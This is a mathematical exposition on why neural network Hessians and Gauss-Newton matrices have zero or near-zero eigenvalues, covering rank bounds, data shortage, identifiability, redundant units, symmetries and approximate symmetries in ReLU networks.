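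Sagun and colleagues stated the bound as $p-n$ because they worked with a single output per example. For classifiers, that output was the probability $q$ of the correct class, which weakens the argument. Suppose there are two classes, and let $s$ be the score margin of the correct one. The loss $-\log q$ has curvature $q(1-q)$ in $s$. Splitting the Hessian at $q$ instead of at the scores puts $(1-q)^2$ of this curvature into the first term and $(1-q)(2q-1)$ into the term they drop. At $q=0.99$ these are $0.0001$ and $0.0098$, so the dropped term holds 99 percent of the curvature. Both splits give a count of $p-n$ for two classes, but for ten classes the safe count is $p-9n$.

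### How many zeros the data cause

Some directions change no output to first order on any input, and these are in the kernel of $J$ for every dataset. Let $\rho$ be the rank that $J$ would have if its rows covered all possible inputs. Then $p-\rho$ zeros have nothing to do with the data, and under squared loss the number of data-induced zeros of $G$ is

$$\rho-\operatorname{rank}J\;\ge\;\rho-nC.$$

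The difference between $p$ and $\rho$ can be large. The linear network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units, 3 outputs and 460 weights has $\rho=60$, because only the 60 entries of the product matrix affect its output. Singh and colleagues proved that if a linear network's weight matrices have full rank, the rank of $G$ is $m(r+C-m)$, where $r$ is the dimension of the space that the inputs span and $m$ is the smallest of $r$, $C$ and the hidden widths. For the network above, this equals $3r$. For random Gaussian inputs, $r$ equals $n$ up to $n=20$ and stays at 20 for larger $n$.

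| Examples | Zeros guaranteed by the bound | Actual zeros of $G$ | Data-induced zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 445 | 445 | 45 |
| 10 | 430 | 430 | 30 |
| 20 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 100 | 160 | 400 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

With 100 examples, the bound still guarantees 160 zeros, but the data cause none of them. A network with more parameters than training outputs therefore doesn't necessarily have data-induced zeros. With 200 examples, the bound guarantees no zeros, but all 400 symmetry-induced zeros remain.

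*The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same levelling off in a convolutional network, which applies one small set of weights at many positions of an image. The ranks of $G$ and of the full Hessian rose with the number of samples until that number reached the input dimension, then stayed constant.

### Shortage and narrow support

With five examples, the 45 data-induced zeros come from having too few samples, and fifteen more random draws remove them. Suppose instead that the last five input coordinates are always zero. The inputs then span at most 15 dimensions, so $G$ has at least $460-45=415$ zeros no matter how many examples are drawn from the same source. Fifteen of these are data-induced, and removing them requires inputs with nonzero values in the last five coordinates.

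A pixel that is black in every image has the same effect. The first-layer weights attached to it never influence the training outputs, which gives one null direction per hidden unit. In the linear network, however, 17 of the 20 directions for such a pixel are symmetry-induced, because the second layer cancels their effect on every input, and only the other 3 are data-induced. In a ReLU network, the cancellation generally fails on inputs where different units are active, so all 20 are data-induced. If the pixel is constant but not black, the null direction for each unit raises the pixel's weight and lowers the unit's bias to compensate.

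We can't always tell from a finite dataset whether a zero eigenvalue comes from having too few samples or from a data distribution with narrow support. For example, a pixel that is nonzero in only one image out of 100,000 will be zero in every image of most 10,000-image samples.

The inputs to a hidden layer can also span too few dimensions. Suppose a layer has $h$ units, each with $k$ incoming parameters including the bias, and the layer's inputs, extended by a constant 1 for the bias, span $r$ dimensions on the dataset. Lanzillotta and Hofmann then count $h(k-r)$ null directions. Moving any distance in these directions leaves the outputs on the dataset unchanged. The shortfall in dimensions can come from the network's parameters instead of the data. If two units in the layer below are copies of each other, their activations agree on every possible input, so more data can't supply the missing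 dimension.

### Low variance and saturated predictions

Inputs with low but nonzero variance produce small, nonzero eigenvalues. For the linear model $f(x)=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ with independent, zero-mean inputs of variance $1$ and $\epsilon^2$, the eigenvalues of $G$ under squared loss are $1$ and $\epsilon^2$. If $\epsilon=10^{-3}$, the second eigenvalue is $10^{-6}$, so it would be counted as zero under a cutoff of $10^{-5}$.

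Kühn and Rosenow estimated how much low input variance contributes to the zero eigenvalues in a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network has 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and 410,880 weights. They rescaled the inputs so that 100 directions had unit variance and the other 2,972 had much less. For comparison, they removed the ReLUs, set the variance of those 2,972 directions to zero and counted the zero Hessian eigenvalues of the resulting linear network. They attributed 383,232 of these to the architecture and 26,748 to the suppressed input directions.

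The second number is small mainly because the comparison network is linear. As with the black pixel, most first-layer changes along a suppressed direction are already null because of the architecture, and only 9 out of 128 are new. In the ReLU network, setting the variance to zero would make all 128 changes per direction null on the data, for a total of 380,416, or 93 percent of the weights. These changes would generally still affect the output on other inputs. So the second number isn't good evidence that narrow data play a minor part in the ReLU network.

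Saturated predictions also shrink eigenvalues without making them zero. With two classes, the factor $q(1-q)$ multiplies each example's contribution to $G$:

| Score margin | $q(1-q)$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 |

The factor is positive at every finite margin. With more classes, $A_i$ likewise has rank $C-1$ whenever the scores are finite, so the kernel of $G$ doesn't depend on how confident the network is. In single precision, however, $q$ rounds to 1 at a margin of about 17, and code that then computes $1-q$ gets exactly 0.

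Uneven confidence across training inputs can make an eigenvalue look negligible next to the others. Suppose a linear classifier has two training inputs, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with margins of 2 and 12. The eigenvalues of $G$ are about $0.05$ and $0.000003$. Moving the weights along the eigenvector of the smaller eigenvalue barely changes the loss, but it does change the score on the second input, so that eigenvalue isn't a data-induced zero.

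### Structural and practical non-identifiability

Statisticians have long distinguished parameters that no experiment of a given kind can determine from parameters that the available measurements determine poorly. Bellman and Åström (1970) introduced the first category in *On Structural Identifiability*, where they asked how much input–output measurements can reveal about a system's internal structure and which experiments would determine its internal couplings uniquely.

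Practical non-identifiability had no agreed definition until Raue, Kreutz and colleagues proposed one in 2009, in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*. They fitted differential equations to measurements of cells, and called a parameter identifiable if its confidence interval is finite. A parameter is structurally non-identifiable if a change in another parameter can exactly compensate for a change in it, as when the misfit is constant along the curve $\theta_1\theta_2=10$. Only a qualitatively new kind of measurement can fix this; more precise measurements don't help. A parameter is practically non-identifiable if the misfit has a unique minimum but, in at least one direction, never rises above the confidence threshold. More or better data eventually fix this.

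To tell structural problems from practical ones, they fix one parameter at a series of values, refit all the others each time, and plot the lowest misfit for each value. A flat curve indicates a structural problem, and a curve that has a minimum but levels off below the threshold indicates a practical one. In their model of a cell-signalling pathway, the curve was flat for four parameters, including both unknown scale factors of the measurements.

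The structural case matches symmetry-induced zeros well. The rescalable ReLU unit $a\max(0,wx)$ has the same flat curve, along which the product $aw$ is fixed. The practical case is a much worse match for data-induced zeros, because it need not involve a zero eigenvalue. Suppose we fit $\tanh(\theta x)$ to one measurement, $0.99$ at $x=1$, with a standard error of $0.05$. The best fit is $\theta\approx2.65$, where the second derivative of the squared, error-weighted misfit is about $0.32$. The usual 95 percent interval computed from this curvature runs from about $-2.3$ to $7.6$. But as $\theta$ grows without bound, the prediction approaches $1$, only a fifth of a standard error from the measurement, so the data give no upper limit on $\theta$. About a hundred repeats with the same average would give one.

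Raue and colleagues therefore warn that the Hessian at the best fit cannot detect practical non-identifiability. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) makes the same criticism of the Fisher information matrix, which coincides with $G$ for squared loss and cross-entropy. It gives two examples of practically non-identifiable parameters. The Fisher matrix gives the first a finite confidence interval, while the second has nearly flat curvature that wrongly suggests a structural problem.

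The test can also classify a data-induced zero as structural. The two-weight linear model fitted to the single example $x=(1,1)$, $y=2$ has a line of minima, $\theta_1+\theta_2=2$, so refitting $\theta_2$ for each value of $\theta_1$ gives a perfectly flat curve. More samples would remove the zero if it comes from a shortage of samples, as in the practical case, but not if every input lies on the line $x_1=x_2$. Wieland and colleagues call a parameter practically non-identifiable when further measurements under the existing experimental conditions can narrow its interval, so a zero caused by narrow support counts as structural under their definition.

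### The large-sample objection

Sagun and colleagues explained the bulk of eigenvalues near zero by the rank bound and by the redundancy of real datasets, which lowers the rank of $G$ further. They expected about $k$ sizeable eigenvalues when $k$ classes form tight clusters. The redundancy argument is sound, but with $k$ class scores and cross-entropy, each cluster can contribute up to $k-1$ nonzero eigenvalues. Ten tight clusters, one per class, could therefore give 90.

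Arjevani's objection that the bulk persists even with unlimited data is clearest in a regression problem. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions, the target is the sum of their positive coordinates, and the network has two hidden layers of $d$ ReLU units and one output. For $d\ge4$, there is a family of exact fits at which the Hessian of the expected loss has at least $d(d+2)$ zero eigenvalues. With $d=20$, at least 440 of the 861 eigenvalues are zero.

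None of these zeros can be data-induced. At an exact fit, $H=G$, and $v^\top Gv$ is proportional to the average of $\|J(x)v\|^2$ over the input distribution. This average is zero only if moving along $v$ leaves the output unchanged, to first order, for almost every input drawn from the Gaussian, which covers every region of input space. Rescaling accounts for $2d=40$ of the 440 zeros, and the other 400 directions are not tangent to the orbits of the network's continuous symmetries.

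Arjevani also objects to relying on $G$ alone. For the same problem, he proves that the Hessian has at least $d(d-1)$ zero eigenvalues at almost every setting where the second layer's weights and biases are positive. Most of these settings are not critical points, and $R$ is not negligible there, so a bound on the rank of $G$ can't explain the zero eigenvalues.

I think the objection rules out data shortage as a general explanation, but the bound still holds. $G$ must have zero eigenvalues whenever $p$ exceeds $nC$, or $n(C-1)$ under cross-entropy. The larger networks trained on 1,000 digits exceed this threshold. For a network trained with cross-entropy on 50,000 images in ten classes, the threshold is 450,000 parameters, so the CIFAR-10 network with 410,880 weights falls just short. Language models are usually far below it. A trillion words or word fragments of training text and a vocabulary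 of 50,000 give $5\cdot10^{16}$ outputs, far more than any current model has parameters.

### Units that are inactive on the data

A large dataset can still contain too little information about a particular unit. For example, the network $f(x)=a\max(0,wx+b)$ with $a=w=1$ and $b=-2$ exactly fits the inputs $-1$, $0$ and $1$, all with target $0$. The unit is inactive on all three inputs, so every derivative of $f$ with respect to the parameters is zero there, and $G$ has three zero eigenvalues. The unit looks redundant because deleting it would not change the network's outputs on this data.

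At $x=3$, however, the unit is active, and the derivatives with respect to $(a,w,b)$ are $(1,3,1)$. Adding this input with its correct target $1$ leaves two zero eigenvalues. Adding $x=4$, with derivatives $(2,4,1)$ and target $2$, leaves one. The remaining null direction is $(-1,1,-2)$, the tangent of the rescaling symmetry. Of the original three zeros, one was therefore symmetry-induced and two were data-induced.

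In a network with one hidden layer, a unit that is inactive on every training input, with $k$ incoming parameters and $C$ nonzero outgoing weights, gives $k+C$ zero eigenvalues. If the unit is active on some open region of other inputs, $k+C-1$ of these are data-induced. The zeros also apply only to small parameter changes. In the example, raising $b$ from $-2$ to $-0.5$ would activate the unit at $x=1$.

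Some units are inactive on every possible input. For example, a unit in the second hidden layer receives only nonnegative activations from the ReLU units below it, so if its weights and bias are all negative, it never becomes active. No data can remove the zero eigenvalues it causes, so they are not data-induced. Whether a unit's zero eigenvalues are data-induced can also depend on which inputs we allow. A first-layer unit may be inactive on all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 but active on a vector with negative entries.

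Most units are active on some training inputs and inactive on others, and their incoming weights matter only on the inputs where they are active. A unit with 129 incoming parameters that is active on only 50 of 10,000 images therefore has at least 79 null directions. Lanzillotta and Hofmann call such units selective. They trained a ReLU network with 67,210 parameters and ten outputs, and examined it on 10,000 images with squared loss. This gives 100,000 training outputs, more than the number of parameters, so the rank bound doesn't force any eigenvalues to be zero. Yet late in training, between 16 and 64 percent of the dimensions of the second and third hidden layers' parameter spaces were null on these images. In the second layer, selective units accounted for roughly three quarters to nine tenths of the null directions. Most null directions remained when fresh images doubled the set, so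 having too few images can't be the main reason for them.

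## Zero eigenvalues caused by redundant units

Redundancy-induced zero eigenvalues occur when a network has more hidden units than are necessary to compute its function, for example because two units compute the same thing or because a unit's outgoing weights are all zero. Adding more data does not remove these zeros, even though no continuous symmetry produces them.

We can count them by subtraction. As before, let $\rho$ be the rank that the output Jacobian would have if its rows covered all possible inputs. Let $q$ be the dimension of the orbit through $\theta$ under the symmetries that preserve the network's function. Then $p-\rho$ independent directions change no output to first order, and $q$ of them are tangent to the orbit, so the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ has

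$$p-\rho-q$$

redundancy-induced zeros. Both $\rho$ and $q$ depend on $\theta$, so this number can differ between two settings of the same network.

A tanh network with one hidden layer has only discrete symmetries, so $q=0$ everywhere, and every zero that survives all possible data is redundancy-induced.

### Units with zero outgoing weight

In a network with one hidden layer and a single output, each hidden unit contributes $a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ to the output, where $a$ is its outgoing weight and $w$ contains its $d$ incoming weights, including the bias as a weight on a constant input. The derivative of the output with respect to $w$ is $a\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x$, which is zero on every input when $a=0$. A unit with zero outgoing weight therefore has $d$ null directions, one for each incoming weight.

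In a tanh network, redundancy accounts for all $d$ directions. In a ReLU network, the rescaling symmetry accounts for one of them, because its tangent vector $(-a,w)$ becomes $(0,w)$ when $a=0$, and redundancy accounts for the other $d-1$. Moving any distance along any of these directions leaves the function unchanged, because the output weight multiplies the unit's activation by zero.

If a tanh unit's outgoing weight $a$ and incoming weights $w$ are all zero, $a$ is a null direction along with the $d$ incoming weights, for $d+1$ in total. Changing $a$ and $w$ together can still change the loss. Setting $a=\epsilon$ and $w=\epsilon u$ adds about $\epsilon^2\,u\cdot x$ to the output, so at an exact fit the squared loss rises in proportion to $\epsilon^4$.

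A ReLU unit that is inactive on every possible input has $d+1$ zeros, one from rescaling and $d$ from redundancy.

### Two copies of the same unit

Now let two ReLU units have the same incoming weights $w$ and nonzero outgoing weights $a_1$ and $a_2$. Together they have $2d+2$ parameters. A small change in these parameters changes the output by

$$\big((\delta a_1+\delta a_2)\,w+a_1\,\delta w_1+a_2\,\delta w_2\big)\cdot x$$

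on inputs where the units are active, and by nothing elsewhere. For this to vanish on every input, the vector in parentheses must be zero. That is $d$ equations in $2d+2$ unknowns, which leaves $d+2$ null directions. The two rescalings account for two of them and redundancy for the other $d$.

One of the $d$ moves outgoing weight from one copy to the other. The remaining $d-1$ pull the copies apart: they change $w_1$ by $u/a_1$ and $w_2$ by $-u/a_2$, where $u$ is perpendicular to $w$. (With $u$ parallel to $w$, the change is a combination of the rescalings and the trade.)

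For example, take two standard Gaussian inputs, no biases, the target $\max(0,x_1)$, and two copies with $w_1=w_2=(1,0)$ and $a_1=a_2=\tfrac12$. The Hessian of the expected squared loss has eigenvalues $1.25$ and $0.25$ and four zeros:

| Null direction | Source | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the first unit | Symmetry | Constant along the orbit |
| Rescale the second unit | Symmetry | Constant along the orbit |
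| Raise $a_1$, lower $a_2$ equally | Redundancy | Constant at any distance |
| Tilt $w_1$ to $(1,\epsilon)$ and $w_2$ to $(1,-\epsilon)$ | Redundancy | Rises by about $0.053\,\lvert\epsilon\rvert^3$ |

The tilt separates the lines along which the two units switch on. Between the lines, where both units or neither were active before, only one is now active and the output is slightly too high. On a finite training set with no input on the original line, a small enough tilt does not change the loss. The loss starts to rise only when one of the lines passes an input.

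With tanh units, pulling the incoming weights of two copies apart changes the output however small the move. Let $a_1=a_2=\tfrac12$ and $w_1=w_2=1$, and consider the output at $x=1$. Raising one incoming weight by $0.1$ and lowering the other by $0.1$ lowers the output by $0.0032$, which adds $0.000005$ to the squared loss at an exact fit. Raising both weights by $0.1$ changes the output by $0.039$ and adds $0.00076$, about 150 times as much. Two tanh copies have $d+1$ redundancy-induced null directions, one for trading outgoing weight between the copies and $d$ for pulling their incoming weights apart.

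When the copies cancel each other, with $a_1=-a_2$, the condition $a_1\delta w_1+a_2\delta w_2=0$ requires $\delta w_1=\delta w_2$. The directions that would otherwise separate the copies now shift both equally, so their contributions still cancel. Every null direction in this case therefore preserves the function at any distance, provided that we follow the orbit for the rescalings.

The count also depends on the number of outputs. With $C$ outputs, each copy has a vector of $C$ outgoing weights, so there are $C$ ways to trade outgoing weight between the two copies. The incoming weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ of the ReLU copies can move apart without changing the outputs to first order only if the outgoing vectors are parallel. Otherwise, no pair of nonzero changes in $w_1$ and $w_2$ cancels in every output. For $d=100$ and $C=10$, two copies have 109 redundancy-induced zeros if their outgoing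 vectors are parallel and 10 if they are not.

Units can be redundant even when they all compute different functions. Suppose four ReLU units have incoming weights $w$, $-w$, $u$ and $-u$, with $w$ and $u$ not parallel and all outgoing weights nonzero. One unit of each pair is active on almost every input, so changing the first pair's incoming weights can add any small linear function of $x$ to the output. The second pair can subtract the same function, which gives $d$ redundancy-induced zeros.

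### Zeros from widening a network

Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, give a matrix rule for duplication. Start from a network at a global minimum with Hessian $H$, copy a unit, and divide its outgoing weights between the copies. The Hessian of the wider network is

$$H'=B^\top HB,$$

where $B$ has a row for each old parameter and a column for each new one. It converts a small change in the wider network into the change in the original network with the same first-order effect. Since $H'$ cannot have a higher rank than $H$, the wider network has at least as many additional zeros as it has additional parameters. In an experiment with a two-unit teacher network and a three-unit student trained to match it, they found two additional flat directions in the student. The nonzero eigenvalues change as well, depending on how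 the split divides the weights.

Sareen and colleagues describe splitting as a symmetry, using the term more broadly than it is used here. They treat the operations as a groupoid, a collection of composable transformations that need not apply at every parameter setting.

A network with no redundant units can have none of these zero eigenvalues. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) reports experiments in which the student and teacher had the same architecture and used the error function, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh, as their activation. The Hessian had full rank at every size tested. A wider student could match the same teacher with its extra units set to zero, and each of those units would then add null directions.

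Evidence that trained networks contain near-copies is harder to interpret. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) examined one-hidden-layer ReLU networks sampled from a Bayesian posterior (a distribution over parameter settings given the data). For each sample, the researchers grouped units with similar activations and looked for combinations of those activations that were constant across the training data. Such combinations were more common in larger networks and appeared in nearly every sample. But units can match on the training inputs and differ elsewhere, so some of the corresponding parameter directions may be data-induced.

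### Copies in a network that does not fit exactly

All the redundancy counts above are for $G$. When the network does not fit its targets exactly, the residual term $R$ can give the loss curvature along some of the directions counted. Fukumizu and Amari (2000) analyzed this case in *Local minima and plateaus in hierarchical structures of multilayer perceptrons*. Much subsequent work on redundant units, including that of Sareen and colleagues, grew out of this paper.

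Any critical point of a network with $h-1$ hidden units produces lines of critical points in the network with $h$ units. One such line comes from copying a unit with outgoing weight $a$ and giving the copies outgoing weights $\lambda a$ and $(1-\lambda)a$. The gradients for the copies' incoming weights are $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ times the original gradient, which was zero. Every value of $\lambda$ therefore gives a critical point, so shifting outgoing weight from one copy to the other is a null direction of the full Hessian.

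Pulling the copies apart is different. For tanh units and squared loss, change $w_1$ by $(1-\lambda)u$ and $w_2$ by $-\lambda u$. The outputs don't change to first order, so $G$ contributes nothing, but $R$ gives the curvature

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\,u^\top Bu,\qquad B=\frac1n\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\,a\,\sigma''(w\cdot x_i)\,x_ix_i^\top.$$

This $B$ is unrelated to the matrix in the widening rule. At an exact fit, $B=0$ and the pulling-apart directions are null directions of the Hessian. Otherwise $B$ is usually invertible, and for $\lambda$ other than 0 and 1 only the trade direction remains null, so the Hessian has just one of the $d+1$ zero eigenvalues that redundancy causes in $G$.

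The signs of the eigenvalues of $B$also determine whether the wider network's critical points are local minima or saddle points. Suppose the smaller network is at a strict local minimum. If $B$ has only positive eigenvalues, the wider network has local minima for $0<\lambda<1$ and saddle points for $\lambda<0$ or $\lambda>1$. If $B$ has only negative eigenvalues, it has saddle points for $0<\lambda<1$ and local minima for $\lambda<0$ or $\lambda>1$. Fukumizu and Amari connected these lines with plateaus, long stretches of training during which the loss hardly falls.

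### Lost rank and shrinking orbits

When a unit vanishes, the symmetry orbit can shrink while the kernel of $G$ grows. The linear unit $f(x)=awx$ with target $0$ is a simple example of both effects. If the inputs have mean square 1, its expected squared loss is $\tfrac12a^2w^2$, which is minimized on the axes $a=0$ and $w=0$.

At $(a,w)=(1,0)$, the Hessian has eigenvalues $1$ and $0$. The zero is symmetry-induced, because rescaling moves this point along the axis. At the origin, both eigenvalues are zero, but rescaling does not move the point, so its orbit has dimension 0 and both zeros are redundancy-induced. Two lines of minima cross at the origin, so moving along either axis preserves the function, while moving along the diagonal to $(\epsilon,\epsilon)$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12\epsilon^4$.

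The origin is a singular point of this parametrization, meaning a setting where $\rho$ is lower than at almost every nearby setting. If symmetry explains the whole kernel of $G$ at those nearby settings, then

$$\text{redundancy-induced zeros}=(\text{drop in }\rho)+(\text{drop in orbit dimension}).$$

For the linear unit this is $1+1=2$. For two ReLU copies with one output it is $d+0=d$. When the copies merge, the subgroup that fixes the setting gains a swap, which does not reduce the orbit's dimension because it is discrete.

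In wider linear networks, the same thing happens when weight matrices lose rank. Let $f(x)=W_2W_1x$ with square $n\times n$ matrices of ranks $n-k_1$ and $n-k_2$. No first-order change in the weights can make the product send an input direction in the kernel of $W_1$ to an output direction outside the range of $W_2$, so $\rho$ drops by $k_1k_2$. The matrices $A$ with $AW_1=0$ and $W_2A=0$ generate the symmetries that leave the weights unchanged, and they also form a space of dimension $k_1k_2$. The network therefore has $2k_1k_2$ redundancy-induced zeros, or 50 when $n=20$ and both ranks are 15. If only one matrix loses rank, there are none.

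This count depends on the network being linear. In a ReLU network, first-layer units can have parallel weight vectors but different biases, so they switch on at different inputs. The weight matrix then has low rank, but the units' activations remain independent, so low rank alone does not make any unit redundant.

### Surplus width in a quadratic network

Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, give a full count for a nonlinear model. A teacher with $p^*$ hidden units generates the targets, and a student with $p\ge p^*$ units learns them from standard Gaussian inputs in $N\ge p$ dimensions. (In this subsection $p$ is a number of units, not of parameters.) Each unit squares its input, and the output is the average over units. Up to a fixed scale, the student computes

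$$\hat y(x)=\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^{p}(w_k\cdot x)^2=\frac1p\,x^\top W^\top Wx,$$

where the rows of $W$ are the weight vectors $w_k$. Replacing $W$ by $RW$ for any rotation $R$ of the $p$ units leaves $W^\top W$, and so the function, unchanged.

The rotations form a group of dimension $p(p-1)/2$. At an exact fit, $W$ has rank $p^*$, so rotations within the remaining $p-p^*$ dimensions do not move it. These have dimension $(p-p^*)(p-p^*-1)/2$, and subtracting leaves an orbit of dimension

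$$pp^*-\frac{p^*(p^*+1)}{2}.$$

Bocchi and colleagues find this many zero eigenvalues of the Hessian with eigenvectors tangent to the set of exact solutions. They find another $(N-p^*)(p-p^*)$ whose eigenvectors are not tangent to it, and these exist only when the student has more units than the teacher. The table applies their formulas to a student with $N=10$ and $p=3$, which has 30 weights.

| Teacher units | Zeros from rotations | Zeros from surplus width | Positive eigenvalues |
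|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 27 |

The first row is easiest to check at the solution where one student unit reproduces the teacher's output and the other two have zero weights. Because of the squaring, the output does not change to first order when those two units' weights change slightly, so their $2\cdot10=20$ weights give 20 zeros. Two of these zeros come from moving either unit's weights in the teacher's direction, which is the start of a rotation that would transfer part of the first unit's contribution to the moved unit. The other $2\cdot9=18$ come from moving either unit's weights in the nine perpendicular directions, which adds something to the output that the teacher does not compute.

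A step of length $\epsilon$ along a unit vector $v$ in one of these 18 directions changes the output by $\epsilon^2(v\cdot x)^2/3$, which raises the expected squared error, without the factor $\tfrac12$, by $\epsilon^4/3$. The zero eigenvalues from surplus width therefore don't enlarge the set of exact solutions, although the loss is very flat in these directions.

The singular-point formula gives the same number. At a nearby setting where $W$ has rank 3, $\rho=27$ and the orbit has dimension 3. At the solution for a one-unit teacher, $\rho=10$ and the orbit has dimension 2. So $\rho$ drops by 17 and the orbit dimension drops by 1, for a total of 18.

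This network also has zero eigenvalues that look like those caused by redundant units but have another cause. Early in training, the student reaches a plateau where its weight vectors are perpendicular to each other and to the teacher's. For $N=10$, $p=3$ and $p^*=1$, the counts from Bocchi and colleagues give 21 zero eigenvalues at this plateau. Three come from rotating the units. The other 18 come from turning a student vector towards a direction perpendicular to all the student and teacher vectors, which changes the output to first order on almost every input. $G$ contributes a curvature of $\tfrac{8}{15}$ along each of these 18 directions, and $R$ cancels it exactly. No unit is redundant, and the 18 zeros come from a distribution symmetry, as in the earlier example of a single squared unit.

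### Null directions transverse to the orbits

Arjevani calls directions that preserve the loss but leave the symmetry orbit "transverse". In the regression network discussed earlier, with two hidden layers of $d$ ReLU units, they arise when all the second layer's weights and biases are positive. Since that layer receives only nonnegative activations, its units never switch off, and the output is

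$$W_3W_2\max(0,W_1x+b_1)+W_3b_2+b_3.$$

$W_2$ and $b_2$ now affect the output only through the products $W_3W_2$ and $W_3b_2$. For almost every setting of this kind, the null directions of $G$ include:

| Change in the parameters | Number | For $d=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change $W_2$, keeping $W_3W_2$ fixed | $d(d-1)$ | 380 |
| Change $b_2$, keeping $W_3b_2$ fixed | $d-1$ | 19 |
| Change $W_3b_2$ and compensate with $b_3$ | $1$ | 1 |
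| Rescale a unit in either hidden layer | $2d$ | 40 |

The total is $d(d+2)$, as already given for the global minima, and the first three rows contain the $d^2$ transverse directions. The argument doesn't depend on the inputs, so the same directions are null for $G$ with any loss function and a training set of any size.

The total can also be derived by counting surplus units. One always-active unit in the second layer would be enough, because that layer only forms a weighted sum. Each of the other $d-1$ units adds $d+2$ parameters and as many zeros. For $d=20$, this gives $19\cdot22=418$ zeros. The remaining 22 come from the 20 first-layer rescalings, the rescaling of the one necessary unit, and the exchange between its bias and $b_3$. Arjevani finds the same total at minima where some of the second-layer units are inactive on every input, because an inactive unit, like a surplus active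 one, contributes one zero for each of its $d+2$ parameters.

Away from critical points, $R$ removes some of these zeros from the Hessian. Changing $W_2$ by a matrix $M$ with $W_3M=0$ preserves the output only while $W_3$ stays fixed. Changing $W_3$ at the same time produces a second-order effect unless the change in $W_3$ is parallel to $W_3$. This effect imposes at most $d-1$ conditions on the $d^2-1$ directions in the table's first two rows, which explains the earlier bound of $d(d-1)$ Hessian zeros in this region.

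Attributing these zeros to redundancy is partly a convention. Two copied units stop being copies after almost any small change, but the settings with positive $W_2$ and $b_2$ fill an open region. Within that region, one can multiply $W_2$ and $b_2$ by an invertible matrix close to the identity and $W_3$ by its inverse without changing the function, just as in a linear network. One could extend this transformation smoothly to all settings by letting it fade to the identity at the region's edge. Arjevani, however, counts only symmetries that one formula defines at every setting. This transformation does not qualify, because applying the same formula outside the region changes the function as soon as second-layer units can switch off.

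Zero eigenvalues caused by redundant units can depend on the activation function. GELU is a smooth approximation to ReLU that is curved even for positive inputs, so a layer of GELU units with positive inputs is not linear. When Arjevani replaced ReLU with GELU at the same weights, in a two-Gaussian classifier with five units per hidden layer, the transverse directions were no longer in the Hessian's kernel, but the zero eigenvalues from logit shifts remained.

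A smaller version of the two-Gaussian classifier, with two units per hidden layer and no biases, has transverse directions that depend on an exact relationship between two units' weights. In Arjevani's experiments, training with the Adam optimizer consistently converged to minima where the two first-layer units have opposite incoming weights, so they are never active together. Each sends a positive signal to one second-layer unit and a negative signal to the other, which keeps that other unit switched off regardless of the negative signal's exact strength. The two negative weights give two null directions, which along with six from symmetries account for 8 of the network's 12 eigenvalues. If the first-layer weights were not exactly opposite, both units would be active on some inputs, and the strength of the negative signals would affect the output there.

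## Nearly zero eigenvalues and broken symmetries

If a parameter transformation only approximately preserves a network's function, the Hessian has small eigenvalues where an exact symmetry would give zeros. Exact symmetries explain a small share of the bulk of near-zero eigenvalues in large ReLU networks, and Kühn and Rosenow propose that approximate symmetries explain most of the rest. In their view, a ReLU network's near-zero eigenvalues are the zero eigenvalues of a linear network with the same weights, raised slightly by the activation function.

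### From a linear network to a ReLU network

Kühn and Rosenow interpolate between the two networks with the leaky ReLU, an activation $g$ that returns $z$ for positive $z$ and $(1-\varepsilon)z$ for negative $z$. The network is linear at $\varepsilon=0$ and an ordinary ReLU network at $\varepsilon=1$.

Four parameters are enough to see the effect. Let $f(x)=a_1g(w_1x)+a_2g(w_2x)$ with a standard Gaussian input, $a_1=w_1=1$, $a_2=w_2=-1$ and an exact fit. The eigenvalues of the expected squared loss are

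$$(2-\varepsilon)^2,\quad \varepsilon^2,\quad 0,\quad 0.$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ the output depends only on the slope $a_1w_1+a_2w_2$, so three eigenvalues are zero. For $\varepsilon>0$, rescaling either unit still preserves the function exactly, because $g(cz)=c\,g(z)$ for positive $c$, so two zeros remain. The third null direction of the linear network raises $a_1w_1$ and lowers $a_2w_2$ by the same amount. Moving along it now raises the output's slope for positive inputs by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ and lowers it by the same amount for negative inputs. The loss depends on the square of this change, so the curvature is $\varepsilon^2$.

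The same cancellation of the linear term occurs in larger networks. Write the output Jacobian as $J=J_0+\varepsilon J_1+\dots$, where $J_0$ belongs to the linear network. Then

$$G=\frac1n\Big(J_0^\top J_0+\varepsilon\,(J_0^\top J_1+J_1^\top J_0)+O(\varepsilon^2)\Big).$$

If $J_0v=0$, the first-order term in the curvature along $v$, $2\varepsilon\,(J_0v)\cdot(J_1v)/n$, is zero. The curvature on the kernel of $J_0$ is therefore at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. A symmetric matrix with curvature at most $c$ on an $m$-dimensional subspace has at least $m$ eigenvalues no larger than $c$, so none of the linear network's zero eigenvalues can rise faster than $\varepsilon^2$. Kühn and Rosenow show that this holds for fully connected networks of any depth and for other activations.

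With two weight layers and Gaussian inputs, the Hessian at an exact fit even splits into two parts. The leaky ReLU equals $(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2})z+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}|z|$. Changing the sign of the input reverses the gradient of the linear part and preserves that of the absolute-value part, so their cross terms average to zero:

$$H=\big(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big)^2H_{\text{lin}}+\big(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big)^2H_{\text{abs}}.$$

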